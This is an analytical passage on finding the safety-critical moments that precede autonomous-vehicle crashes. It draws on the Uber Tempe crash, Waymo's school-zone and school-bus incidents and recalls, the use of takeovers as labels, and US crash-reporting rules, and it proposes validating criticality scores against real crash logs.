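| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | The software keeps changing its label for her |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an imminent collision |
| about 1 s | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

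The operator braked only after the impact. The car had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but it didn't predict where she was going. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains why. The software could label something a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. When it labelled Herzberg a vehicle or a bicycle, it treated her as travelling along the next lane. When it labelled her an unknown object, it treated her as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier movement.

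About six seconds before the impact, the car was driving at 43 mph. At that speed, a car whose brakes respond at once and slow it by 8 m/s² must start braking 1.2 seconds before reaching an obstacle to stop in time. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, at almost exactly the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. If the car had then braked at 6 m/s², it would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 21 mph instead of 39. It didn't brake, and the alarm came a second later. Uber had also switched off the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car (Streetsblog, 2019).

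A backward search like XMind's would probably pick the decision at about 1.2 seconds. Repairing only that decision would not fix the car's failure to recognise a person away from a crosswalk. Scores based on the software's own predictions would have stayed low until then, because the software predicted no collision.

The NTSB looked for the causes of the crash, not the last moment when it could have been avoided. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Neither finding identifies a state in which the driving policy had to choose an action.

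### The comparison with an attentive driver

Operators also reconstruct conflicts in simulation to test whether a good human driver would have done better. Waymo puts a model driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", into the same conflicts as its cars and compares how each fares. The model driver is sober and already looking at the hazard, so it is a stricter standard than the average driver in crash statistics.

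According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 when a nine-year-old girl ran out between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

Waymo says its car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The NTSB account gives neither speed.

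If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 8 m/s², the robotaxi needs 3.2 m to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.2 m to slow to 14 mph. The human in the model therefore starts braking 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at that speed. A small change in the assumed reaction time would remove the robotaxi's advantage or double it.

The comparison also takes the car's speed before braking as given. With constant braking, a car's *squared* speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. Here, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced it by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. A car that started at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 225, so with the same braking from the same point it would have stopped before reaching her.

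The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The decisive choice may therefore have come before the child was visible, when the car passed a line of vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released this account.

Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more informative, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and never drives drunk avoids many fatal crashes in the first role without having to handle an emergency. However, reconstructions of human crashes are unlikely to reveal mistakes that only a robotaxi makes.

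### A repair that may not have worked

Some of those mistakes cause no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

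The car was right to stop, and its query was about the right thing. The decisive moment came afterwards, when it had to choose between waiting and driving on. No crash followed, so no crash rate includes the incident. Time to collision would not have flagged it either, unless a child had stepped out.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update meant to correct their behaviour around school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At least one of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from a human, which a change to the driving software alone might not prevent.

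Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and another had been in a collision after following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

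The crash counts justify considerable trust in the car at ordinary intersections, but they are no reason to expect the same skill beside a school bus or at a closed lane. Those situations are too rare to affect the average, and the recalls identify them more clearly than any crash rate does.

### Takeovers as labels

Engineers could use the times at which human supervisors take over test cars to label critical moments, but not every takeover marks one. A supervisor may take over because she sees a danger, because the car reports a fault, or because she feels uneasy. Only the first reason has much to do with whether the choice of action mattered. Even then, nobody knows what the car would have done, so an engineer has to let the policy continue in simulation to find out whether the takeover was necessary.

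A more serious problem is that takeover records miss the hazards nobody noticed. In Tempe, the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, so a classifier trained on takeovers would learn that the preceding five seconds were uneventful. An attentive supervisor can also miss a hazard if the car happens to get through it safely. A low rate of takeovers may therefore mean good driving, easy roads or poor supervision.

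Late takeovers could also make the automation's crash record look better than it is, because a supervisor who grabs the wheel just before a crash is technically driving when it happens. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes as automated, and the Standing General Order requires a report whenever the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

Driverless cars have no supervisor, but they can request help from remote staff. These requests mark moments when the software is uncertain, much as high entropy does in some policies. The request about the school bus correctly marked a safety-critical state. But a car sends no request when its software is confident and wrong, so requests share the main weakness of scores based on the policy's own estimates.

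### What the reporting rules require

Since 2021, the Standing General Order has required companies that operate automated cars on US public roads to report crashes. NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Since June 2025, the order's thresholds for reporting minor damage have been closer to those for human drivers. A report contains coded facts, such as the severity of injuries and the car's speed, and a narrative of the crash. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive.

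A company can meet the requirements that Teoh and colleagues describe by describing what happened. It doesn't have to identify critical states, test other actions or explain why a learned policy chose the action it did. The RAVE checklist, which researchers are developing into an international standard, sets out good practice for comparing crash rates, so it doesn't cover these steps either. Waymo also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough to release, but that is the company's own process.

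### Checking critical states against real crashes

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the states marked by value scores, rollouts or mask networks are the ones that precede real crashes or near-crashes. The crash-rate studies don't score individual moments, and those that do rely on simulators, games or recordings of ordinary traffic.

Such a test could use existing methods. An engineer would match the ten seconds before each real crash with ten-second stretches from the same road, in similar traffic, that ended without incident. She would then compute the criticality score for both sets without knowing which was which. If the method marked 30 of 40 stretches before crashes as critical, and only 4 of 40 ordinary ones, its marks would clearly be related to real harm.

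The engineer would still have to replay each marked moment in a simulator to separate safety-critical states from merely dangerous ones, but she could check the simulator against the recorded crash. The freeway case suggests that ten seconds is also too short for some mistakes.

Few crashes are suitable. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from seven months of Waymo's reports, each of which injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. A moving Waymo's choices are likely to have mattered much in at most the remaining 18, and in most of those another road user ran into it. Near-crashes would provide more cases, but the Standing General Order doesn't collect them systematically.

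The test requires sensor logs, which only the operators have. Outsiders can read the crash narratives, but the operators write them. Jang had a language model read these narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The coded contact areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this in only 7 of them.
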